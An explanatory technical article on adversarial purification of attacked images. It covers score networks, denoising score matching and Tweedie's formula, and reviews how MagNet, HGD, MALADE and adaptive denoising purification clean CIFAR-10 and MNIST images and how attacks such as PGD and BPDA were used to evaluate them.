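# Adversarial purification with score networks: cleaning attacked images in a few denoising steps

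## What is a score network, and why might it clean an attacked image?

An attacker who knows an image classifier can make it mislabel a picture by altering the picture too slightly for a viewer to notice. Adversarial purification tries to undo the alteration before the picture is classified. A separately trained generative or denoising model cleans every incoming image, attacked or not, and the classifier labels the cleaned copy. In *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021) built such a purifier from a score network, a neural network trained to estimate the direction from a noisy image towards clean data. Their method, adaptive denoising purification (ADP), cleans an image in a few updates.

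### Attacks and accuracy

Researchers usually test purification on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, frogs and trucks. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, giving 3,072 numbers, which are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier err. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8/255 per number, about 0.031, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) formally define a successful attack in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. An attack on an image x with label y succeeds if it finds a change δ, within the limit in every entry, such that x + δ is still a valid image and the classifier's top label for it differs from y.

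Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that a system labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that it labels correctly. Yoon and colleagues tested an undefended WideResNet, a standard convolutional classifier, with 36.5 million parameters. It scored 95.80% on clean images and 0.00% on attacked ones. Robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the defence, so a weak attack can also produce a high figure. Croce and colleagues stress that robust accuracy is only an upper bound, because a better attack might find a perturbation that the first one missed.

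The basic search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

x ← Π( x + α sign(∇L) )

L is the classifier's loss on the true label, and its gradient shows how each of the 3,072 numbers should change to increase the loss. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus, α is a small step such as 2/255, and Π moves any number that is too far from its original value back to the limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, 2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls PGD the standard benchmark attack. AutoPGD (APGD) is a variant that adjusts its own step size and can maximize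 several loss functions.

Mądry and colleagues also used PGD for defence. In adversarial training, the developer trains the classifier on images with the worst perturbations PGD can find, so that it learns to classify them correctly. Their CIFAR-10 network still classified 46% of images correctly under strong attack. Purification leaves the classifier unchanged. The developer trains the purifier separately, often without class labels, and Yoon and colleagues expect this to reduce accuracy on clean images less than adversarial training does.

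When a purifier is placed in front of the classifier, the attacker has to decide which gradient to follow. The crudest choice is to ignore the purifier and run PGD on the classifier alone, which Yoon and colleagues call a preprocessor-blind attack. A full-gradient attack differentiates through every purification step as well as the classifier. This can take a lot of computation, and the gradient may vanish or explode over many steps.

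Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, devised a way round this for any part of a model that has no useful gradient. Their attack, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), runs the real purifier forwards but replaces it with a simple function when computing the gradient, usually the identity function, because a purified image looks much like its input. So the attacker purifies the image, takes the classifier's gradient at the purified copy, and applies the resulting step to the unpurified image. Croce and colleagues warn that this attack can be weak against purifiers with many iterations.

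Many purifiers also add random noise, so the same image gives a different gradient on every run. To compensate, attackers average the gradient over many runs, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). They combine it with BPDA or the full gradient.

### The score

Suppose a probability density p over all arrays of 3,072 numbers is high for arrays that look like CIFAR-10 photographs and close to zero for static. The score at x is ∇ log p(x), the gradient of the log density with respect to the image. It is also an array of 3,072 numbers, and it points in the direction in which the log density rises fastest. A density must integrate to one over all images, and for a flexible model nobody can compute the normalising constant this requires. The score doesn't depend on that constant, because the constant only adds a fixed term to log p, and that term has zero gradient.

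Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, described two obstacles to learning this gradient from photographs. First, real images seem to lie on a thin surface within the space of all arrays, and off that surface the density is zero, so its logarithm has no gradient. Second, a network has little data to learn from in regions where training images are scarce. In a toy experiment with two clusters of points in the plane, their estimated scores were reliable only close to the clusters. When they trained on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the loss fell at first and then fluctuated irregularly. It converged when they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, which is almost invisible.

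So the score that these networks learn is the score of noisy data. Let x be a clean image and let

y = x + σz

be its noisy copy, where z holds 3,072 independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one, and σ sets the strength of the noise. The density of noisy images is the clean density blurred by a Gaussian:

q(y) = ∫ N(y; x, σ²) p(x) dx

This density is positive everywhere and smooth, so ∇ log q(y) exists at every y. When σ is small, q is close to p.

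### Learning the score by removing noise

Ideally, a network s would minimise its expected squared distance from the true score:

½ E‖s(y) − ∇ log q(y)‖²

This loss can't be computed directly because ∇ log q(y) is unknown. Denoising score matching (DSM), which Pascal Vincent introduced in 2011, replaces the unknown term with one that can be computed.

The derivation starts by multiplying out the square. The term ‖∇ log q(y)‖² does not involve the network, so training can ignore it. The cross term is −E[s(y) · ∇ log q(y)]. Because q times ∇ log q is just ∇q, this equals −∫ s(y) · ∇q(y) dy. Now substitute the integral that defines q. The gradient acts only on the Gaussian, and the cross term turns into −E[s(y) · ∇ log N(y; x, σ²)], an average over pairs of a clean image and its noisy copy. Completing the square again gives, up to a constant,

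½ E‖s(y) − ∇ log N(y; x, σ²)‖²

For a Gaussian, ∇ log N(y; x, σ²) is −(y − x)/σ². The loss is therefore

½ E‖s(y) + (y − x)/σ²‖² = (1/2σ⁴) E‖y + σ² s(y) − x‖²

Everything needed to compute this loss is available during training, because the developer adds the noise to the photograph and knows exactly what was added. The right-hand side, which is how Yoon and colleagues write the loss, is the loss of an ordinary denoiser. Minimizing it finds a function s such that the noisy image plus σ² times s is as close as possible to the original.

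The two readings of the loss together give a formula for the best possible denoiser. Of all functions of y, the one with the smallest expected squared error is the conditional mean E[x | y], the average of all the clean images that could have produced y, each weighted by its probability. To connect it to the score, differentiate the integral for q:

∇q(y) = ∫ ((x − y)/σ²) N(y; x, σ²) p(x) dx = q(y) (E[x | y] − y)/σ²

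Dividing by q(y) and rearranging,

E[x | y] = y + σ² ∇ log q(y)

This identity is Tweedie's formula. The best estimate of the clean image is exactly the noisy image plus σ² times the score. The purification paper *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same identity and also shows that lowering the DSM loss proportionally lowers the squared error of the learned score.

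An example with one number in place of 3,072 makes this concrete. Suppose that the clean value is +1 or −1 with equal chance, that σ is 0.5, and that the noisy value turns out to be 0.6. If the original was +1, the noise was −0.4; if it was −1, the noise was +1.6. The ratio of the two Gaussian densities is

exp( (1.6² − 0.4²) / (2 × 0.25) ) = exp(4.8) ≈ 122

so +1 has a probability of about 0.992. The conditional mean is 0.992 − 0.008, or 0.984. In general, for this pair of points, the best estimate is tanh(y/σ²), which here is tanh(2.4). Tweedie's formula then gives the score as (0.984 − 0.6)/0.25, about 1.53. It is positive, so it points up from 0.6 towards +1, and a step of σ² times the score reaches the best estimate in one move.

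The estimate is 0.984 rather than 1 because it gives a little weight to the other possibility. For images, the same weighting produces blur. When several clean photographs could lie behind a noisy one, the conditional mean is their weighted average, which may not look like a photograph.

### One network for many noise levels

The score depends on the noise level σ. For an observed value of 0.6 and σ = 0.2, the best estimate is 1 to many decimal places and the score is 10. For the same observed value and σ = 1, the estimate is tanh(0.6), about 0.54, and the score is −0.06. The score now points weakly the other way, toward zero, because so much noise has blurred the two points into a single hump centred there.

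Faint noise preserves detail in the data but leaves most of the space empty of training examples, so the network learns poor directions there. Heavy noise spreads examples into those regions but wipes out detail. The noise-conditional score network (NCSN), which Song and Ermon introduced in 2019, covers a range of noise levels with one network by taking the level σ as a second input. They first used ten levels in geometric progression, from σ = 1 down to σ = 0.01.

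Training sums the DSM losses over all noise levels, so the losses need to be of similar size. The target at each level is −(y − x)/σ² = −z/σ, and its squared length scales as 1/σ². The loss at σ = 0.01 would therefore outweigh the loss at σ = 1 by a factor of 10,000. Song and Ermon multiplied each level's loss by σ² to cancel this imbalance.

A year later, *Improved Techniques for Training Score-Based Generative Models* (Song and Ermon, 2020) revised the set of noise levels used to generate new pictures. The sampler starts from random values and works down from the strongest noise level to the weakest, applying Langevin updates, each of which is a step along the score plus fresh random noise. For the samples to be varied, the strongest noise should be about as large as the greatest distance between any two training images, which is 50 for CIFAR-10. Neighbouring levels must also be close enough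 for their noisy images to overlap. Gaussian noise of level σ in D dimensions has a length very near √D σ, with a standard deviation of only about σ/√2, so the noisy images at each level form a thin shell. The shells of the original ten levels did not overlap at all. NCSNv2, the new version, uses 232 levels for CIFAR-10, each roughly 4% above the next. Yoon and colleagues followed this method to train their purifier on 232 levels, from 50 down to about 0.0085.

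With so many levels the old way of supplying σ became a burden. The 2019 network kept a separate set of parameters in its normalisation layers for every level, and the memory this took grew in step with the ladder. Song and Ermon observed that the length of the score is roughly proportional to 1/σ, both in theory for a simple Gaussian and in trained networks on real images. They therefore dropped σ as an input and divided a single output by it:

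s(y, σ) = s(y)/σ

The training loss came out about the same as before, and the generated samples were better.

NCSNv2 also provides a practical test of Tweedie's formula. At the end of sampling, a picture still contains noise with a standard deviation of about 0.01, and one application of the formula removes it. On CIFAR-10 this step improved the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better), from 31.75 to 10.87, although viewers could hardly see any difference. Song and Ermon caution that this measure reacts strongly to slight noise, and the inception score, another common measure of sample quality, worsened slightly, from 8.73 to 8.40. Still, the step evidently removed something that a person would overlook but that affected a neural network used to score images, which is encouraging for cleaning attacked images.

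### What the undivided output measures

Purifiers in the line of ADP work directly with s(y), the output before the division by σ, so its meaning matters for everything that follows. Put s(y)/σ into the weighted loss for one noise level:

σ² × ½ E‖s(y)/σ + (y − x)/σ²‖² = ½ E‖s(y) + (y − x)/σ‖² = ½ E‖s(y) + z‖²

The network learns to return −z, the negative of the unit-variance noise, at every noise level σ from 50 down to 0.0085, so the target no longer depends on the strength of the noise. The network's output s(y) approximates σ times the score, and Tweedie's formula becomes E[x | y] = y + σ s(y).

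In the two-point example, if the original was +1, then z was −0.4/0.5 = −0.8 and the target is 0.8. The ideal output is σ times the score, 0.5 × 1.53, or about 0.77. This is slightly below 0.8 because there is a small chance that the original was −1.

On a noisy CIFAR-10 image, the squared length of z is a sum of 3,072 squares that average one each, so the length of z is close to √3072, or about 55. Song and Ermon calculate that it varies by only about 0.7 from draw to draw. The length of s(y) should also be near 55 at any noise level, though in practice it will be somewhat less, because a conditional mean is shorter on average than the thing it estimates. The shortfall grows where noise is hard to tell from fine texture. The direction of s(y) therefore indicates what to remove, but its length gives very little information about how much, so a purifier has to get its step size from somewhere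 else.

Without σ as an input, the network also has to infer the noise level from the image alone. This would be impossible from a single number, since a value of 0.6 could arise at any σ. It looks quite feasible from 3,072 numbers because noise at a given level has such a predictable length, and the good samples from NCSNv2 suggest that the network does this. An attacked image that has received no Gaussian noise is a more unusual input because it has no true σ to infer.

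### Random noise and chosen perturbations

Yoon and colleagues conjecture that such a network can work as a purifier because an attacked image is a clean image plus a small unwanted signal, and the network is trained only to find such signals and point away from them. Other purifiers of the time used energy-based models, which learn the log density itself (up to a constant) and yield its gradient only as a by-product, so a model can fit the density fairly well and still give poor directions. DSM trains the network to output the direction itself. Hoang and colleagues add that the classifier tends to be more accurate where the data density is high, and the score points toward higher density.

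The attack's size is also well within the range of noise the network was trained on. A perturbation that uses the full 8/255 in every entry has a Euclidean length of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.031 has almost the same length, and that σ is some 35 levels above the lowest that Yoon and colleagues used in training. A purifier also has to change its input much less than a sampler does. NCSNv2 takes 1,160 updates to turn random values into a CIFAR-10 picture (five at each of 232 levels), whereas an attacked image is already within 8/255 of a real photograph in every entry.

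The difficulty is that an attack pushes the image much farther in one direction than random noise does. Random noise with σ = 0.031 moves the image about 0.031 along the attack's direction, up or down, and spreads the rest of its length over the other 3,071 dimensions. The attack moves the image 1.74 along that direction, about 55 times as far. A normal draw 55 standard deviations from its mean does not happen, so training will never have included anything like this perturbation. The network may still remove it, since networks often do well on inputs unlike their training data. But the DSM loss does not guarantee this, because it is an average over random draws in which attacked images have practically no weight.

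Even a perfect denoiser has this weakness. In the two-point example, let the original be +1 with σ = 0.5. Random noise pushes the value below zero, where the best estimate has the wrong sign, in about 2.3% of draws. Because such draws are rare, the estimator still has the lowest average error. But an attacker who can shift the value by 1.1 puts it at −0.1 every time, and there the best estimate is −0.38. For images, the attacker can also exploit the fact that the purifier is a differentiable network, like the classifier behind it. Anyone with a copy can use its gradients to look for perturbations that it fails to remove.

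## How did earlier learned denoisers clean images?

Researchers put trained denoisers in front of classifiers for several years before ADP. MagNet and the high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD), both from 2017, clean an image in one pass through a neural network. MALADE, from 2018, applies its network many times and uses the output to estimate the score, so it is a direct predecessor of ADP. All three use some form of autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce an image, usually after reducing it to a simpler form.

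### MagNet

In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) assumed that normal images lie on a thin surface and attacked images lie off it. Their system has a detector, which rejects images that seem far from the surface, and a reformer, which moves the remaining images closer to it. They trained autoencoders for both parts on only normal images, without labels, to minimize the mean squared error between each image and its reconstruction.

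Meng and Chen trained MagNet's autoencoders on clean images for MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, but added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.025 for CIFAR-10. With this noise, the training loss equals the DSM loss at a single noise level, up to a constant. By Tweedie's formula, the difference between such an autoencoder's output and its input estimates σ² times the score, where σ is the noise's standard deviation, but MagNet just passes the output to the classifier. The CIFAR-10 autoencoders had only three convolutional layers, with at most three filters each.

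The detector rejects an image if the autoencoder reconstructs it badly. On CIFAR-10, a further check compares the classifier's probabilities before and after reconstruction, which should differ little for a normal image. Meng and Chen first tested attackers who knew the classifier but not MagNet. Their strongest attack, by Carlini, looks for the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier instead of staying within a fixed limit. The version that measures size by Euclidean length reduced the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 0.0%, and MagNet raised it to 93.7%.

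Meng and Chen also counted an attacked image as a success if the detector rejected it, so their measure is not robust accuracy in the usual sense. Counting rejections this way is how MagNet could score 99.9% on one set of attacked CIFAR-10 images but only 86.8% on clean ones.

Meng and Chen also ran Carlini's attack through the reformer with the detectors removed, and accuracy fell to zero. They thought that no defence was likely to withstand an attacker who knew all its parameters, so they tried to make theirs unpredictable. They trained eight autoencoders together, with a term in the loss that rewarded different outputs, and had MagNet pick one at random for each test. When an attack was built on one autoencoder, accuracy was about 0% with that autoencoder, more than 90% with any of the others, and about 81% with a random pick.

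The 81% follows from the other two figures. Accuracy is zero when the random pick matches the attacker's choice, which happens one time in eight, and about 93% otherwise. Seven eighths of 93 is about 81. Picking at random doesn't help against an attacker who can fool all eight at once.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, did this without access to the defender's autoencoders. They trained 32 of their own and searched for an image x′ that minimised

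‖x′ − x‖² + c Σ ℓ(x′) + d Σ m(x′)

Here ℓ measures how far the classifier is from the attacker's chosen label after one of the reformers has processed the image, m measures how far the image exceeds one detector's threshold, and the sums run over the local copies. The constants c and d balance keeping the perturbation small against making the attack succeed. The resulting images also fooled the defender's MagNet 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% of the time on CIFAR-10, even though the attacker had to produce a particular, randomly chosen wrong label.

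The defence forced the attacker to make larger changes. On CIFAR-10, the mean length of the perturbation rose from 0.30 to 0.45. This is still much smaller than the 1.74 of a perturbation that changes every pixel value by 8/255, although an attack of this kind may change single pixels by more than that.

Carlini and Wagner also broke APE-GAN, a similar one-pass denoiser trained on attacked images. This time they ran the attack directly through the denoiser and succeeded every time. The denoiser made the attack's perturbations worse, increasing the mean distance from the original images from 4.3 to 5.8.

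### HGD

MagNet's training images contained no attacks, so its autoencoders may never have learned what to remove. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, trained on attacked images instead. They made 210,000 attacked images from 30,000 training photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used gradient-sign attacks of one to eight steps on three classifiers, separately and together, with perturbation limits between 1/255 and 16/255. Their denoiser is a U-net, an autoencoder with side connections that carry fine detail past the narrow middle. It estimates the perturbation and subtracts it from the image.

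Liao and colleagues first used an ordinary pixel loss, the sum of absolute differences between the cleaned image and the original:

L = ‖x − x̂‖

On test images attacked at 16/255, the denoiser reduced the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but the classifier's accuracy fell slightly, from 14.4% to 13.8%. A simpler autoencoder without the side connections left a much larger error of 0.0360 but raised accuracy on the attacked images to 36.7%. It also lowered accuracy on clean images from 76.7% to 58.3%.

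To find out why, Liao and colleagues compared the classifier's internal activations on the original and cleaned images, layer by layer. The small error left after denoising grew through the layers, and by the top layer it was nearly as large as for the untreated attack and far larger than for an image with random noise. They call this the error amplification effect. They also found that the denoiser had removed only part of the perturbation. The remainder probably still pointed in much the same direction as the attack, which would explain why it affected the classifier so much more than noise did.

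HGD therefore replaces the pixel loss with one that measures the error inside the classifier:

L = ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖

where f(x) is the output of a high layer. In the version that Liao and colleagues preferred, f gives the logits, the scores for each class just before the classifier turns them into probabilities. This needs a trained classifier but no labels, since the target is simply the classifier's response to the original photograph. They also trained a version on the classification loss, which does need labels.

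With the logit loss, accuracy at 16/255 was 69.2%, and clean accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. The denoiser also protected a different classifier, a ResNet, almost as well as a denoiser trained for that network. A version of HGD placed first among 107 teams in a 2017 competition on adversarial defences.

The cleaned images, however, had larger pixel errors relative to the originals than the attacked ones did. Liao and colleagues concluded that HGD removes some of the attack and also adds a perturbation of its own that makes the image easier to classify.

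The paper describes some of these tests as white-box, but according to a footnote, the attacker knew only the classifier. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, replied that security against someone unaware of the defence is of little use, because any serious attacker will consider that there might be one. HGD is differentiable and involves no randomness, so they could run ordinary PGD through the denoiser and classifier together, using the models that Liao and colleagues had released. With perturbations limited to 4/255, accuracy fell to 0%, and targeted attacks produced the chosen wrong label every time. Liao and colleagues had measured 75.2% accuracy for their preferred version at the same limit.

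Training on attacks didn't help because the attacks targeted classifiers without a denoiser. Liao and colleagues computed them once, before training began, whereas adversarial training computes new ones throughout training against the current network. Liao and colleagues suggested generating attacks during training as future work.

### MALADE

Srinivasan, Marban and colleagues (2018), in *Robustifying Models Against Adversarial Attacks by Langevin Dynamics*, replaced the single pass with a random walk towards images of higher density. They called the method MALADE, from "MALA for defense"; MALA is the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, a standard way to draw samples from a distribution. Srinivasan and colleagues published it in the journal *Neural Networks* in 2021, the year in which ADP appeared. Each update has the form

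x ← x + α ∇ log p(x) + κ

where α is the step size and κ is fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation δ. The score comes from a denoising autoencoder r, whose residual r(x) − x estimates σ² ∇ log p(x) by Tweedie's formula, where σ is the training noise and p the density of the noisy images. One update therefore moves the image along the residual by a factor of α/σ². With α = σ² and no added noise, it just replaces the image with the autoencoder's output, as MagNet does.

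Srinivasan and colleagues trained with noise of variance σ² = 0.15 on MNIST (a standard deviation of about 0.39) and 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a 200-class reduced version of ImageNet. These values are a compromise between faint and heavy noise. For each dataset, they then tuned the step size and number of steps on training or validation images and kept both fixed for the test images. They don't report the chosen step sizes, but their illustrations show images after as many as 25 steps. They warn that a large step can move the image off the data surface altogether.

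#### The missing Metropolis correction

The "Metropolis-adjusted" in the name refers to a check after each update. A Langevin walk samples exactly from p only if its steps are infinitely small. Suppose p is a normal distribution with variance one, and the noise has the usual variance of 2α. Then a walk with α = 0.1 settles down to a variance of about 1.05, and one with α = 0.5 to 1.33. The Metropolis correction removes this error by sometimes refusing to move. It accepts a step from x to x′ with probability

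min( 1, p(x′) g(x | x′) / ( p(x) g(x′ | x) ) )

where g is the density with which the update proposes a move from one point to the other. If it rejects the step, the walk stays at x for that turn.

MALADE leaves out this check, despite its name. Srinivasan and colleagues cite earlier work in which the uncorrected walk behaved reasonably for moderate steps. The check would also require the ratio p(x′)/p(x), which an autoencoder that estimates only the gradient does not directly provide. The omission probably matters little for purification, which doesn't need an exact sample from p. A walk long enough to produce one would end at a random digit regardless of where it started, and the classifier would be right about one time in ten.

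#### Adding the class

Even a short walk can cross into the wrong class. In one example from the paper, an attacker had altered a handwritten 6 so that the classifier read an 8. A walk along the ordinary score removed the traces of the 8 but carried the image into a neighbouring cluster of 5s. To prevent this, Srinivasan and colleagues replaced the marginal density p(x), which covers all digits together, with the class-conditional density p(x | y), which covers only images with label y. The true label of a test image is unknown, so they average over the possible labels:

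x ← x + α E[∇ log p(x | y)] + κ

with each label weighted by its probability given the current image. To estimate this average they trained a supervised denoising autoencoder, whose loss also contains the classifier's output on the cleaned image:

E[ ‖r(x + ν) − x‖² − 2σ² log p(y | r(x + ν)) ]

Here ν is the training noise and y is the true label. The second term penalises reconstructions for which the classifier gives the true class a low probability. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that if σ is small, the classifier's probabilities are correct, and all classes are equally common, then the residual of the best such autoencoder is σ² times the average they want.

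The difficulty is that this average is equal to the ordinary score. By Bayes' rule, log p(x | y) is log p(x) + log p(y | x) − log p(y). The last term doesn't depend on x, and the gradient of the middle one averages to zero because probabilities sum to one:

Σ p(y | x) ∇ log p(y | x) = Σ ∇p(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

In the two-point example from the previous section, suppose the classes are +1 and −1, σ = 0.5, and the observed value is 0.6. The conditional scores are 0.4/0.25 = 1.6 for class +1 and −1.6/0.25 = −6.4 for class −1. Weighted by the class probabilities given the observed value, 0.992 and 0.008, they average about 1.53, the same as the score computed without classes.

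Yet in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, the supervised autoencoder gave higher accuracy than the unsupervised one at every strength of PGD attack they tried. The most likely reason is that the conditions of the proof don't hold in practice. A real classifier's probabilities are often wrong, especially on unusual images, and a standard deviation of 0.39 is not small. The extra term then trains the autoencoder to produce images that this particular classifier labels correctly, much as HGD's version with labels does.

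#### Results

Srinivasan and colleagues tested against attacks more carefully than the developers of MagNet and HGD had. They used PGD and BPDA, combined BPDA with EOT over 30 random runs, and tried the elastic-net attack, which favours changes to a few pixels. The MNIST results below are percentages of attacked images classified correctly. The usual perturbation limit for MNIST is 0.3, much larger than for photographs, because the digits are nearly black and white.

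| Attack on MNIST | Undefended | Adversarially trained | MALADE | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, limit 0.3 | 0.00 | 93.71 | 94.22 | 95.76 |
| BPDA with EOT, limit 0.3 | not applicable | not applicable | 82.48 | 91.54 |
| PGD, limit 0.4 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 93.51 | 92.18 |
| BPDA with EOT, limit 0.4 | not applicable | not applicable | 62.15 | 80.65 |
| Elastic-net attack | 0.00 | 0.01 | 31.00 | 30.59 |

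Mądry and colleagues trained the adversarially trained classifier for a limit of 0.3. At that limit, the classifier alone did better than MALADE did under BPDA with EOT, but at 0.4 it failed completely, while MALADE still left most images correctly classified. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute MALADE's robustness to its randomness. The walk may end anywhere in the right cluster, so an attacker can't aim the image at a particular spot where the classifier errs. But some of the apparent robustness came from poor gradients. At a limit of 0.4, 93.51% of images were still classified correctly under PGD through the purifier, compared with 62.15% under the cruder BPDA with EOT. The comparison between the supervised and unsupervised autoencoders used only PGD, so it may not hold under BPDA with EOT.

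On photographs, the method gave almost no protection by itself. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, a standard classifier with MALADE had an accuracy of 0.48% under PGD. MALADE raised the adversarially trained classifier's accuracy from 32.86% to 33.89%. On TinyImageNet with a limit of 4/255, it raised accuracy from 0.20% to 0.26% for a standard classifier, and from 12.78% to 13.23% for one trained by a variant of adversarial training. Accuracy might have been lower under BPDA with EOT, for which Srinivasan and colleagues report no results on either dataset.

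The largest gain on CIFAR-10 was against the boundary attack, which uses only the classifier's predictions and gradually shrinks a perturbation that already fools it. MALADE raised the adversarially trained classifier's accuracy under this attack from 34.97% to 73.57%. But random black and white specks on 5% of the image reduced the accuracy of MALADE with the same classifier to 11.12%. Srinivasan and colleagues suspect that the regions where a classifier errs become more complicated with larger images and models, and they list better gradient estimates in high dimensions as future work.

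### From one noise level to many

Better gradient estimates are what the multi-level score network offered two years later. The table compares the four designs.

| | MagNet | HGD | MALADE | ADP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | Clean on MNIST, noisy on CIFAR-10 | Attacked | Noisy | Noisy |
| Labels in training | None | None in the main versions, but a trained classifier | Yes, and a trained classifier | None |
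| Gaussian noise levels in training | None on MNIST; one (0.025) on CIFAR-10 | None | One per dataset (about 0.39 on MNIST, 0.1 on the others) | 232 on CIFAR-10, from 50 to about 0.0085 |
| Passes per image | One | One | Many | A few updates on each of several noisy copies |
| Randomness at test time | Optional choice among several autoencoders | None | Fresh noise at every step | Noise once, before the first step |

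MALADE needed a single noise level that suited the whole walk. But the amount of noise in an image changes as a purifier works on it, so a network trained at one level soon receives images unlike those it was trained on. Training a network at 232 levels gives it examples close to the images at each stage. Yoon and colleagues expected this variety to help against different kinds of attack too. They also dropped the labels and the classifier from training, so the same score network can be used with any classifier.

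The number of steps also changed. Purifiers based on energy-based models, which also take Langevin steps, typically need more than 1,000 of them. Yoon and colleagues found that accuracy rose much faster when they followed the network's output without adding fresh noise. One-pass denoisers also remained in use. Denoised smoothing, for instance, places one in front of a classifier to obtain a robustness guarantee.

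ADP inherited from MALADE the central idea that a denoiser's correction estimates the score and that a purifier can follow it repeatedly. It also inherited the squared pixel error as its training loss. Liao and colleagues had shown that a denoiser can remove more than half of the pixel error without improving accuracy, because the classifier amplifies the remaining error. The DSM loss has no term for the classifier's response, so a lower loss does not by itself mean that the classifier will classify the cleaned image correctly.

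## How does adaptive denoising purification work, and how long is each step?

ADP has three stages, according to Yoon and colleagues' conference slides. It adds random noise to mask the attack, removes the noise in a few deterministic updates, and averages the classifier's outputs over several copies cleaned this way. Each update moves the image in the direction of the network's output, s(x). The length of s(x) is a poor guide to how much noise to remove, so ADP re-estimates a suitable step size at every update.

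### From an incoming image to a label

The purifier first adds Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation σ to the incoming image x, whether or not anyone has attacked it:

x₀ = x + ε

Yoon and colleagues add noise with standard deviation σ = 0.25 to CIFAR-10 images. An attack changes each of an image's 3,072 values by at most 0.031, so the noise is larger than the perturbation in about 90% of them. The noisy image also looks more like the network's training images than the attacked image did.

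After adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, Yoon and colleagues clip every pixel value to the range from 0 to 1. Without clipping, the noise would push a nearly white value of 0.9 above 1 in about a third of draws. Clipping therefore makes the noise in very bright and very dark areas weaker than 0.25 and not quite Gaussian, unlike the noise in training.

Next come up to T updates of the form

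x_t = x_{t−1} + α_{t−1} s(x_{t−1})

where α is the step size and s is the NCSNv2 output before any division by the noise level. No randomness enters after the first stage, so the same x₀ always leads to the same cleaned image.

ADP does all this S = 10 times, with a new draw of ε each time, and passes the ten cleaned copies to the classifier. For each copy, the classifier returns a softmax output, a list of ten class probabilities that sum to one. ADP averages the ten lists and picks the class with the highest mean. This can give a different answer from a majority vote. Suppose six copies get 55% for cat and 45% for dog, while four get 5% for cat and 95% for dog. A majority vote would pick cat by six to four, but ADP picks dog because the averages are 35% for cat and 65% for dog.

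Yoon and colleagues also tried combining the copies' predictions by vote and by averaging before the softmax. Under a BPDA attack with EOT, accuracy rose as they added copies up to ten, then levelled off. The benefit may be smaller against stronger attacks. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) attacked purifiers that run a reverse diffusion process, using gradients taken through the purifier. Averaging more runs raised accuracy on clean images, by about eight percentage points in one setting with 40 runs, but robust accuracy stayed about the same.

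### Training without a Markov chain

Earlier purifiers of this kind relied on an energy-based model trained by maximum likelihood. A network computes an energy U(x) for every image, and the density is

p(x) = exp(−U(x)) / Z

where Z is the normalising constant. To make photographs more probable, training has to lower their energy and raise the energy of images that the model itself would generate. The gradient of the log likelihood with respect to the network's parameters θ is

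E_model[∇_θ U(x)] − E_data[∇_θ U(x)]

The first average is over samples from the model, which nobody can draw exactly, so the developer has to approximate them with a chain of Langevin updates during training. The second average is over photographs and is easy to compute.

Denoising score matching needs only photographs and random noise. Yoon and colleagues prefer it mainly because it trains the network on the direction that the purifier will follow. A score network also needs less computation at test time, because it returns the direction in a single forward pass. An energy-based purifier needs both a forward and a backward pass at every update to differentiate the energy.

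### Updates without fresh noise

Energy-based purifiers usually clean an image with the Langevin update

x ← x − (α/2) ∇U(x) + √α ε

where ε is a new draw of unit-variance noise at every step. After enough steps the result no longer depends on the starting point, and so the attack has no influence on it either. The purifier by Hill, Mitchell and Zhu that Yoon and colleagues used for comparison took 1,500 steps.

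A small calculation shows why a short Langevin run does so little. Suppose that near the current image the density is a Gaussian with standard deviation σ around a clean image μ, and that each value of x starts at a typical distance of σ from μ. Let α be 0.1σ², so that the gradient term moves x 5% of the way to μ. The fresh noise then has a standard deviation of √0.1 σ, or about 0.32σ. After the update, the mean squared distance per value is

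0.95²σ² + 0.1σ² = 1.0025σ²

The image is as noisy as before because a Langevin update is meant to draw samples from the noisy density, and a typical sample from that density contains noise of strength σ. Without the fresh noise, the mean squared distance falls to 0.90σ² after one step and 0.36σ² after ten. The average effect of the attack on the image's position shrinks by 5% per step with or without fresh noise, but after a short Langevin run the classifier still receives an image with the full noise.

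Yoon and colleagues compared updates with and without fresh noise on CIFAR-10, measuring accuracy under BPDA. Dropping the noise gave the model trained by maximum likelihood only a slight speed-up, and only in short runs, while the DSM network did far better with deterministic updates. They present this as an empirical finding and note that deterministic updates are not guaranteed to converge. The comparison is good evidence of how quickly each purifier cleans an image, but poor evidence of how well it resists an attacker who differentiates through it, because BPDA ignores the purifier's gradient.

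By Tweedie's formula, a single step of size α = σ along s(x) would lead to the conditional mean of the clean image. But this estimate is blurred after heavy noise, and shorter steps let the network revise it.

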